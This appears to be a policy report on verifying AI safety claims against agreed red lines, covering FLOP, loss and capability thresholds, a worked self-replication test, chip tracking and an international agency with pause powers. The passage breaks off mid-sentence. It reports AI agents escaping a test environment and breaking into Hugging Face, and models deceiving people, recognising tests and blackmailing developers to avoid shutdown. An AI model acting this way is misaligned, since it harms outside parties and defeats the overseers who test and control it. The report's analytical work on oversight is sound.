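# Independent verification of AI safety claims against agreed red lines, and the case for an international agency with pause powers

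## What is proposed, and what exists today

Independent verification of AI safety claims means checking what a developer or government says about an advanced AI system, using evidence that does not depend on trusting that developer or government. The claims mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Recent proposals would check them against red lines, which are limits on what an AI system may do, be able to do or be used for that the parties agree never to cross. Some proposals add an international agency that could halt the development of a system when its developer cannot show that it is safe. No such agency exists, and governments have not agreed on the red lines.

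The demand in its present form comes from Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who spoke at the opening of the 63rd session of the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September 2026. Türk (2026), in *HRC63*, asked the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to come together around agreed red lines, and called for independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. Including supply chains extends the request beyond the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, to the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which have much of the equipment and many of the factories behind advanced chips. Those governments therefore have leverage over the industry that few others have. As a rough test, Türk said that a system is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid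 being switched off.

A week after the speech, Türk issued an open letter, which Global Issues summarised in *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). The letter called voluntary self-regulation by companies "nowhere near sufficient" and urged the host countries to verify what AI systems can do and to make companies report serious incidents. In the speech, Türk did not ask for an agency or a power to stop anything, though others had already proposed an agency.

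### The deadline at the end of 2026

Two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched a forerunner of Türk's demand at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Their *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with working definitions and robust enforcement. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The organisers want any treaty to include clear prohibitions, verification that auditors can carry out, and an independent body to oversee it. For verification, they suggest an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

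Their timetable was more modest than the headline, with treaty talks beginning only at the end of 2026. States were to endorse some first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define a verifiable set at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. By December, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a ministerial statement would launch them.

In early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments had announced no agreement on red lines. Two texts from the autumn come closest. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The organisers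 had hoped for this sort of coalition, but its request to "consider" a body does not open negotiations.

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. In the full text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, better incident reporting, and mechanisms for developers to shut down their models. The text contains no red lines and no penalty for signatories that do nothing. CeSIA said it lacks teeth, Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration.

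### The Hugging Face incident

Much of the autumn's urgency goes back to July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI models. Türk's office took the episode as a sign that frontier capabilities are advancing faster than the safeguards, according to Citizen Digital's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*. Anthropic, Meta and other companies have reported similar incidents while testing agents, according to Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*. The OpenAI incident changed the debate for two reasons. First, earlier evidence that models might slip out of control had come largely from experiments designed to look for it, whereas this incident harmed an outside company that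 had no part in the test. Second, it happened during testing, so a rule that applies only at product launch would have come too late.

### Three claims that need different evidence

"Verification" covers at least three tasks, which diplomatic texts tend to treat as one. Each task checks a different kind of safety claim. Under a red line against AI systems that can attack a power grid without human help, for example, a developer may claim that its model cannot do this, or that the model perhaps could but its safeguards prevent it. A government may claim that nobody on its territory is secretly training such a model. People who argue about whether AI agreements are "verifiable" often have only one of these claims in mind.

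To support a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, testers run evaluations, which measure what it can do. They need access to the model, preferably in a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, along with good tools and enough time. They also need skill at elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability, because otherwise a low score may show only that they did not try hard enough. A single success refutes the claim, but even a hundred failures support it only to the extent that the testers worked as hard as a determined attacker would. A result also applies only to the version tested, since further training or better software around the model can add abilities. The model's own behavior may also make results unreliable. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* quotes Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, as saying that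 tests show frontier models can deceive people and can tell when they are being tested.

**The safeguards prevent it.** Checking this claim means examining a whole system and the organisation that runs it. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring, protection against theft, and isolation of test environments. A verifier has to attack the safeguards as the developer has actually installed them, then check records of which alarms went off, who responded and how long it took. OpenAI's July incident was a failure of safeguards, regardless of what anyone had believed about the agents' abilities. If someone steals a model, or its developer publishes it for download, most of the protections stay behind on the developer's servers, and a skilled user can remove much of what remains. The developers who signed the Paris Declaration acknowledged that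 risk.

The developer holds most of the evidence for both of these claims, which is a reason to put the burden of proof on the developer. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, took that position. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* makes developers responsible for demonstrating, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that red lines will not be crossed. A proof would be much stronger evidence than a test, because it would settle the matter within its assumptions, while a test cannot rule out attacks that nobody tried. In practice, developers mostly offer tests, joined by argument into what engineers call a safety case.

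**Nobody is training it in secret.** Testing cannot verify this claim, because the state making it presents no model to test. The evidence has to come from physical things and from people: chip purchases and locations, a building's electricity use, satellite images, inspections, and employee reports. At sites a state has declared, the verifier also needs a way to confirm that the computers did the work they were supposed to do.

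A search that finds nothing is strong evidence that no project exists only if it would probably have found one. Suppose an outside government puts the probability of a hidden project at 20%, and its search would detect such a project 80% of the time. After an empty search, the probability is (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8), or about 5%. If the search would detect a project only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to about 15%. The same reasoning applies to a capability test that a model fails. In both cases, the verifier has to know how good its methods are before it can interpret a clean result.

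Verifying one claim does not verify another. A country could submit every model it declares to honest and expert testers and still train a forbidden one in an uninspected building. An inspector who accounted for every chip in a data centre would still not know whether a model trained there was dangerous.

### How developers make and run a frontier model

Developers build frontier models using specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar processors, which do huge numbers of multiplications at the same time. Few companies design these chips and fewer can manufacture the best of them, so a large order can be traced through its makers, shippers and buyers. A supplier, or the government that licenses its exports, can also stop the delivery.

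The chips go into a data centre, a building or campus where fast cables link tens or hundreds of thousands of them to work on one problem. A large data centre draws as much electricity as a city and needs cooling on the same scale, so it is visible from outside and inspectors have a site to visit.

The next step is training. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start out random. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts well and has learned a great deal about language, programming and the world. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts,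 and the program adjusts the weights to favour what scored well.

The scale of training has a common measure, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation. Engineers estimate the total for the text-prediction phase by a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Running the model forward on a token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. Training a made-up but realistic model with 200 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens of text would therefore take 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A good AI chip of 2024 sustains perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the training would take about 70 days on 10,000 chips, or about 1,900 years on one. The main reason to think an agreement could be checked is that training on this scale takes many chips running for a long time,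 and those chips have to be housed somewhere.

Running a finished model, called inference, uses the same chips as training. It takes about two operations per weight for each token, so the model in the example could process 60 trillion tokens with the computation used to train it. Electricity use therefore doesn't show whether a busy data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference, since much of its computing time is spent running the model as it attempts tasks.

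Before release, a developer tests the model and often uses it inside the company. It can then release the model by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling access, which lets it change the safeguards or withdraw the model later. If it instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. The Paris commitment on shutdown applies to model operations within the developers' control, including training and internal use, so it does not cover copies that others hold.

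An agency could place its gate at any of these points. The 21 countries called for testing just before launch, when there is a finished model to examine but an escape like the one in July may already have happened. A gate before training would prevent more, but the agency would have to decide based on plans, forecasts and the behaviour of earlier models.

### The bodies that exist, and the powers they lack

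The UN has two new institutions for AI. Secretary-General António Guterres said the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to give all countries the same evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to give each of them a voice (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, where Guterres said AI was spreading faster than anyone, including its builders, could keep up with (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The second meeting is due in New York in May 2027, according to UNRIC. That is a long gap, since leading companies release new models every few months.

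Government institutes that test advanced AI models for safety have formed a network outside the UN, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The signatories in Paris thought it could help make test methods and results easier to compare across countries, and the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* think it is well placed to help with verification.

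None of the three may inspect a data centre, compel a company to hand over a model or a document, or halt a training run. The panel assesses research, the Dialogue hosts discussions, and the network helps its members measure things in the same way. An individual government may have stronger powers under its own law, but they apply only within its territory or market. In its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) argued that any scheme has to settle what leverage exists when a major AI company declines to take part or to comply.

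At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by independent and credible oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day, at the Security Council, he added common methods to evaluate and verify risks.

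It is unclear how firm the timetable is. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a report by the UN's news service carried by allAfrica, described the same appeal as a call to begin discussions, which is much weaker than a call to have a framework in place by November 2027. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and the UN had not chosen a successor when the summit met. The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). "Oversight" could mean anything from an annual report to an inspectorate, and Guterres did not propose a power to halt development in the reported remarks.

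### The order of the work

An agency with pause powers would have to do its tasks in a fairly fixed order, since most of them depend on the one before. It would first define the red lines precisely, because inspectors cannot enforce a red line that two honest experts would read differently. It would then find the chips and data centres covered by the agreement, including any that a state has not declared, and check that the declared ones are doing the work their owners describe. Through these two tasks, the agency would address secret training and also learn which models exist, and so which ones it should test against the red lines.

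Test results usually need interpretation, so someone has to judge the developer's whole argument for safety, and that person should not depend on the developer for income. Before this work can start, the member states have to decide who votes, who inspects, and who may see commercial and military secrets. The power to pause means little until they have done so. The agency would also need grounds for a stop order that its members accept in advance, a way to make a company or a great power obey it, and a standard of evidence for letting the work resume.

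## Writing a red line that can be checked

At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the Chinese and Western scientists of IDAIS agreed on five red lines:

- No AI system should have the ability to replicate or upgrade itself unless it has "explicit human approval and assistance". The line covers exact copies and also new systems at least as able as the original.
- No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
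- No system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- No system should be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

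The scientists wrote these as principles and called for methods to put them into practice before any system comes close to crossing the lines. An inspector could not apply the text as it stands. An agent that asks for a larger computing budget to finish its job is increasing its power, but whether it does so "unduly" is a matter of opinion. "Substantially" needs a comparison, which might be a textbook, a search engine or last year's models. Whether a loss of a million dollars is serious depends on the size of the company that bears it.

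The replication line is also grammatically ambiguous. If a person approves a copy but doesn't help make it, readers could disagree about whether the system has crossed the line. The text doesn't specify whose approval counts either. Cloud software routinely starts extra copies of a model when demand rises, and nobody approves each one.

The red line on deception is the hardest to check because a model that deceives inspectors gets the same test results as one that passes honestly, so inspectors can catch only failed attempts at deception.

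Vague wording is useful in diplomacy because governments can sign it before they agree on details. A treaty could keep the Beijing wording in its main text and put the tests and numbers in an annex that a technical body can amend. The Chemical Weapons Convention works roughly this way, with a general ban on poisonous chemicals as weapons and separate lists of the chemicals that inspectors track.

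### What a limit can restrict

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* divides red lines into limits on uses and limits on behaviours, and describes behaviours as what AI systems can do. An inspector has to separate what a system does from what it could do, because each requires different evidence. Negotiators can also restrict how developers build systems, by limiting the scale of training or certain kinds of research.

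| Limit on | Example | What a verifier can measure | Who can measure it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | No AI system decides to launch nuclear weapons | Procedures, contracts, installed software, records of decisions | Mostly the user's own government | Secret use, and a switch of use that takes minutes |
| Behaviour | No system seeks power unduly | Logs of real work, incident reports, staged tests | The developer, which holds the logs, and testers with access | Acts that have not happened yet, or that a model avoids when it recognises a test |
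| Capability | No system can carry out a major cyberattack alone | Success rates on set tasks | AI safety institutes and other testers with access to the model | Abilities that testers fail to elicit, or that better software adds later |
| Training scale | No training run above a set number of FLOP | Chips, running time, electricity | Inspectors at the data centre | Better methods that get more ability from the same FLOP |
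| Research activity | No recursive self-improvement without human oversight | The share of experiments that AI systems design, human approvals, computing time | Auditors inside the developer | Work spread over several sites, and ideas in people's heads |

The limits that are easiest to measure tend to be the least directly connected to harm. A large training run is hard to hide, but it hurts nobody by itself. A ban on AI nuclear launch decisions addresses the danger directly, and the United States and China already accept the principle, but neither could check the other's compliance without access to its nuclear command system. An agreement that relied on only one kind of limit would leave that kind's gaps uncovered, so a serious draft needs at least two kinds.

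The research limit is the newest and the least developed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written for Anthropic, argued that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. "Oversight" has the same weakness as "unduly", because an employee who approves a thousand AI-designed experiments a day is overseeing very little. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) argued that the share of model development work done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance scores.

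*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of that work, how well models choose experiments. Each model worked on eight open-ended research problems. It designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions and chose what to try next, until it had used 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours had passed. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work on the same problems and used the best human attempt on each as the baseline. A model that reached the same score with half the experimental compute counted as twice as efficient. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

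A treaty could use a number like this, although it covers only part of research. TasteVal gives the model a problem, so it does not test whether the model can pick a good one. A score measures what a model could do rather than how much research a company has handed over to it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

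### The self-replication line, worked through

Negotiators might turn the Beijing replication line into a rule like the following, which an inspector could apply. The numbers are illustrative, and the rule leaves out self-improvement, which belongs under a limit on research.

A system crosses the line if it can get a working copy of itself running on a computer its operator does not control, without a named officer of the developer approving that copy in writing and without a person carrying out any of the steps. A "copy" is any model that scores at least 90% as well as the original on a fixed set of tests, so it can be a new system as well as a duplicate. The definition also settles the argument over "approval and assistance", because a system that has either one does not cross the line.

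To test whether a model can copy itself, the testers build an imitation of the internet, with a cloud-computing company, payment accounts and a dummy file the size of the model's weights. This network has to be sealed, because a successful test on the real internet would break the rule. The testers tell the model to copy itself, and they use a version that does not refuse, since the red line is about what the model can do. The task has four stages: reach the file, get it past the security controls, obtain a computer, and start the copy.

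The pass mark is no complete success in 200 attempts. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in 200 independent attempts is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. A pass therefore rules out only success rates above about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. If a company ran 10,000 such agents and every one tried, about 150 could succeed without contradicting the test result. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 attempts with no success.

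The warning threshold should be based on the success rate at each stage, because this gives earlier notice than complete successes do. Testers can start some runs at each stage, with the earlier stages already done, and record how often the model completes that stage. Suppose it completes each of the four stages 20% of the time and the stages are independent. It then completes all four in 0.2⁴ of attempts, or 0.16%, so 200 attempts will usually include no complete successes. If the rate per stage doubles to 40%, the overall rate rises sixteenfold to 2.6%, and testers should expect about five complete successes in 200 attempts. Because a single doubling can take a model from no complete successes to several, the warning threshold has to be well below 20% per stage.

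Some runs will be unclear because the software crashes, a tester accidentally helps the model, or the model's notes suggest it knew it was in a test. Under the rule, the testers fix the problem and repeat those runs once within 30 days. If more than 5% are still unclear, the testers report that the developer has not shown that the model is safe, and the agency treats the model as if it had reached the warning threshold.

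That last step resolves doubt in the public's favor, in line with the IDAIS position that developers must show that they will not cross a line. But a badly built test could then delay a harmless model, at great cost to its owner. A fair rule might make the agency responsible for faults in its own equipment and the developer responsible for everything else, including a model that behaves differently when it detects the test.

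### Thresholds for training scale

A limit on training scale avoids most of these difficulties, because inspectors need only count operations. The fullest draft of such a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a coalition led by the United States and China, with these rules for new training:

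| Total training FLOP | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval, and the coalition monitors the run |
| Below 10²² | Free |

As a rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token. A developer could therefore train a model with 40 billion weights on 4 trillion tokens and stay just under the prohibition, at 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a model with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens would take 9 × 10²¹ FLOP and need no approval.

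The prohibition is deliberately strict. Nobody knows at what scale training produces dangerous abilities, and Scher and colleagues think that setting the threshold too high would do far more damage than setting it too low. They also point out that several strong models are only a little above the threshold. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. A threshold ten times higher would have allowed both. Under the draft, people could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

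The draft restricts training because a restriction on use would come too late. Once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control every computer that could run it, which would take much more intrusive measures.

The draft bans any concentration of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 16 of them need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10²². The chip limit therefore makes the higher threshold hard to cross in secret, but a small group could cross the lower one undetected.

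So low a limit would outlaw the successors of nearly every leading AI product. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up useful capabilities and impose costs on industry, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. Anyone who thinks the danger is much smaller than they do will find the limit unreasonable, and counting FLOP cannot settle that disagreement.

### Why the number goes stale

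A FLOP threshold is a stand-in for ability, but the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling as researchers find better training methods and better data. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years. After a little more than four years it would take less than 10²², and the MIRI draft requires no approval below that level. Progress also comes in jumps. By the same estimates, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

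California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish said that the 10²⁶ threshold, used alone, had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

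Some readers took this as bad news for any treaty that relies on computation. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that unmonitored groups of chips might soon be enough for dangerous models. Someone replied in the same thread that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. The disclosure weakens the MIRI thresholds less than the American ones, since a run that used 10²⁵ FLOP would still be ten times over the MIRI prohibition. But it undermines the idea that a threshold can stay fixed.

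Evidence on how quickly the pace can change comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It used OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. For each token, one takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. The loss comes from the text-prediction phase of training, so it does not depend on later reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models, all scored on the same set of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times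 as fast. An improvement of 0.1, which took four and a half years at the old rate, takes less than eight months at the new one.

That bend in the curve has other possible explanations. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up this phase of training for two years and then released the accumulated progress at once, which would make much of the jump a one-time catch-up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape is an artefact of measurement, but doubted it. Larger training runs also lower the loss, so the curve does not show the effect of better methods alone. The catch-up explanation makes a permanent sevenfold speed-up less likely, but a threshold schedule based on the trend up to 2025 would still have failed within months.

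### Ways to revise a threshold

Under the MIRI draft, members can change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. The simplest method is a schedule that divides the thresholds by three every year unless members vote otherwise. This requires no new evidence and leaves little to lobby over, but it would soon cover very small machines. After four years, the 10²² threshold would fall to about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which one good 2024 chip can perform in four days. Scher and colleagues foresee that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

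To slow that decline, they would also restrict research into better training methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Monitored training runs would have to use methods from an approved list, and a new algorithm in such a run would be evidence of forbidden research. This would keep the FLOP numbers useful for longer, but it would restrict scientific inquiry and be harder to enforce, because ideas are much easier to hide than data centres.

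Another method ties the limit to test results. The agency tests the strongest models that developers have trained below the limit, and lowers the limit when one of them reaches a warning threshold. The limit then depends directly on what models can do, but at least one model gets too close before anything changes.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based on loss and other measurements, which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. A loss limit would catch better methods that a FLOP limit misses, but it would not account for reinforcement learning. The table shows loss beside Anthropic's combined index of ability, using figures from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*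 (2026), a report on Kaplan's post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan added that a limit on this phase alone would push developers to use more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave.

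Limits on loss also become less effective over time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared 19 downloadable reasoning models and found that ability at the same loss rose by 6.9 index points a year, while the best downloadable models gained 13.3. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov calls far from given, a cap on loss would slow progress by half at most.

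Developers can also manipulate the number. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss but may be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but developers might use subtler ones, such as unusual training data or a different way of splitting text into tokens. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit as part of a larger set of measures. They would also restrict new training methods, because unused discoveries would otherwise pile up and cause a sudden leap in capability once somebody broke the limit.

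The most workable red line probably combines limits on FLOP, loss and ability, with a review when any one of them is reached. FLOP can be estimated before training starts, loss during training, and ability only at the end, so each measure covers a different period.

### The size of the safety margin

However the agency defines its thresholds, it will test at intervals and then need time to decide. Ability goes on rising in the meantime. If it doubles every T months, the agency tests every g months and a decision takes d months, the largest rise before anyone acts is

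rise = 2^((g + d) / T)

Sherburn found that the experimental efficiency of frontier models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If tests are six months apart, a model that scores just under the warning threshold could have successors four times as efficient by the next test. If the decision then takes another three months, they could be eight times as efficient. The warning threshold therefore has to be no higher than an eighth of the red line.

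The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which nobody knows well. Sherburn's 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months. A second rate comes from METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. Among recent models, that length doubled about every 3.5 months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's early 2026 update.

| Measure | Doubling time (months) | Rise in 6 months | Rise in 9 months |
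|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal efficiency, fast end of the interval | 1.7 | 12-fold | 39-fold |
| TasteVal efficiency, central estimate | 3.0 | 4-fold | 8-fold |
| METR task length | 3.5 | 3.3-fold | 5.9-fold |
| TasteVal efficiency, slow end of the interval | 5.0 | 2.3-fold | 3.5-fold |
| TasteVal, by final score | 14.6 | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold |

The last row comes from the same benchmark. When Sherburn scored models by the quality of their final results instead of by how much computing they saved, the acceleration disappeared. The choice of unit therefore determines the margin, and a developer that wants a lenient rule will argue for the unit that shows slower progress. Missing a red line is worse than warning too early, so the faster rate is the safer basis until there is reason to think it overstates the danger.

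Measurement error adds to the margin. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.9 times the central estimate, so an agency that wanted to allow for an underestimate of that size would need a factor of about 15 instead of 8.

In the self-replication example, trouble began when the success rate per stage rose above 20%. If that rate also doubled every three months, an eightfold margin would put the warning at 2.5%. A model at that level would succeed about five times in 200 runs of one stage, and testers could conclude only that its true rate was probably between 1% and 6%.

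Negotiators might set a red line for AI research at ten times the efficiency of the best human experts. With tests twice a year and three months for decisions, the agency would have to issue a warning at 1.25 times the human level. Claude Opus 5.5 was already past that in October 2026, at 2.3 times. An agency that tested every month and decided within two weeks would need only a 1.4-fold margin, so it could wait to issue the warning until a model reached about seven times the human level.

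## Finding the chips and data centres that fall under the agreement

An agency can apply its limits only to computers it knows about, so most proposals start with the hardware. Anyone can copy code or model weights in minutes, but the chips cost around $30,000 each and depend on a few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that sits beside them.

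*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the control of this hardware into three jobs for governments: tracking new chips, finding existing chips that nobody has declared, and making sure that declared chips are used within the rules. It concludes that the search for undeclared chips fails first as limits get stricter, because smaller sites then start to matter.

### How small a site can break the limit

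Take a chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. In a day it does 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, so

chip-days needed = training limit ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹)

The MIRI draft prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes about 29,000 chip-days. The California and New York laws start at 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes 2.9 million chip-days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW), and the power figures in the table are scaled down from that.

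| Chips on the site | Power draw | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 9.5 months | 79 years |

Suppose negotiators want any hidden site to need at least a year to break the limit, so that someone has time to notice it. With a limit of 10²⁴, states would have to declare every site with more than about 80 chips. With a limit of 10²⁶, they could ignore sites with fewer than about 7,900. A site with 7,900 chips draws 10 MW and needs industrial cooling, so analysts have a fair chance of seeing it from outside. A site with 80 chips draws about 100 kW, as much as a mid-sized commercial building, and fits in a shipping container.

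These figures make the inspectors' job look easier than it would be. Scher and colleagues assume that a cheat would use less precise arithmetic, which runs faster, and keep the chips busier. Each chip would then do 2.5 times as much, and the two cut-offs would fall to about 30 and 3,200 chips. Even the 16 H100s that their draft allows outside monitored sites would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years instead of five.

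Better training methods also lower the cut-off. If they become three times as efficient each year, an ability that 7,900 chips can train in a year today will take about 100 chips in four years, so even under an agreement that starts with a high limit, inspectors would eventually have to look for very small sites.

### Declarations, and the records to compare them with

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state has 120 days to give the agency a register of its covered clusters, listing each cluster's location, the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and how they are connected. The state must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, since an owner could otherwise write off good chips as scrap. Owners of small clusters would move their chips to larger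 monitored sites and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

The 120 days look optimistic beside the timetable in the same draft's appendix. Under that timetable, authorities register sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (chips with the combined power of that many H100s) on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Registering the smallest clusters takes two years. Most of the world's AI chips are in large sites, so the register would soon cover most of the computing power. But a cluster of 80 chips could stay unregistered for two years, and it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP within one year.

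States' declarations will be incomplete, because honest states will overlook clusters at universities and start-ups and dishonest ones will leave some out on purpose. To find the missing clusters, the agency would compare the declarations with sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. These records matter most for secret state projects, because even a classified programme has usually bought its chips from a commercial supplier.

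Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has already used public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That is only 5% of the total, but a tenth of those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

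Inspectors can check a register without counting everything on it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose that they pick registered chips at random and ask to see them. If a share q of the chips has gone missing, the chance of finding at least one gap in n checks is

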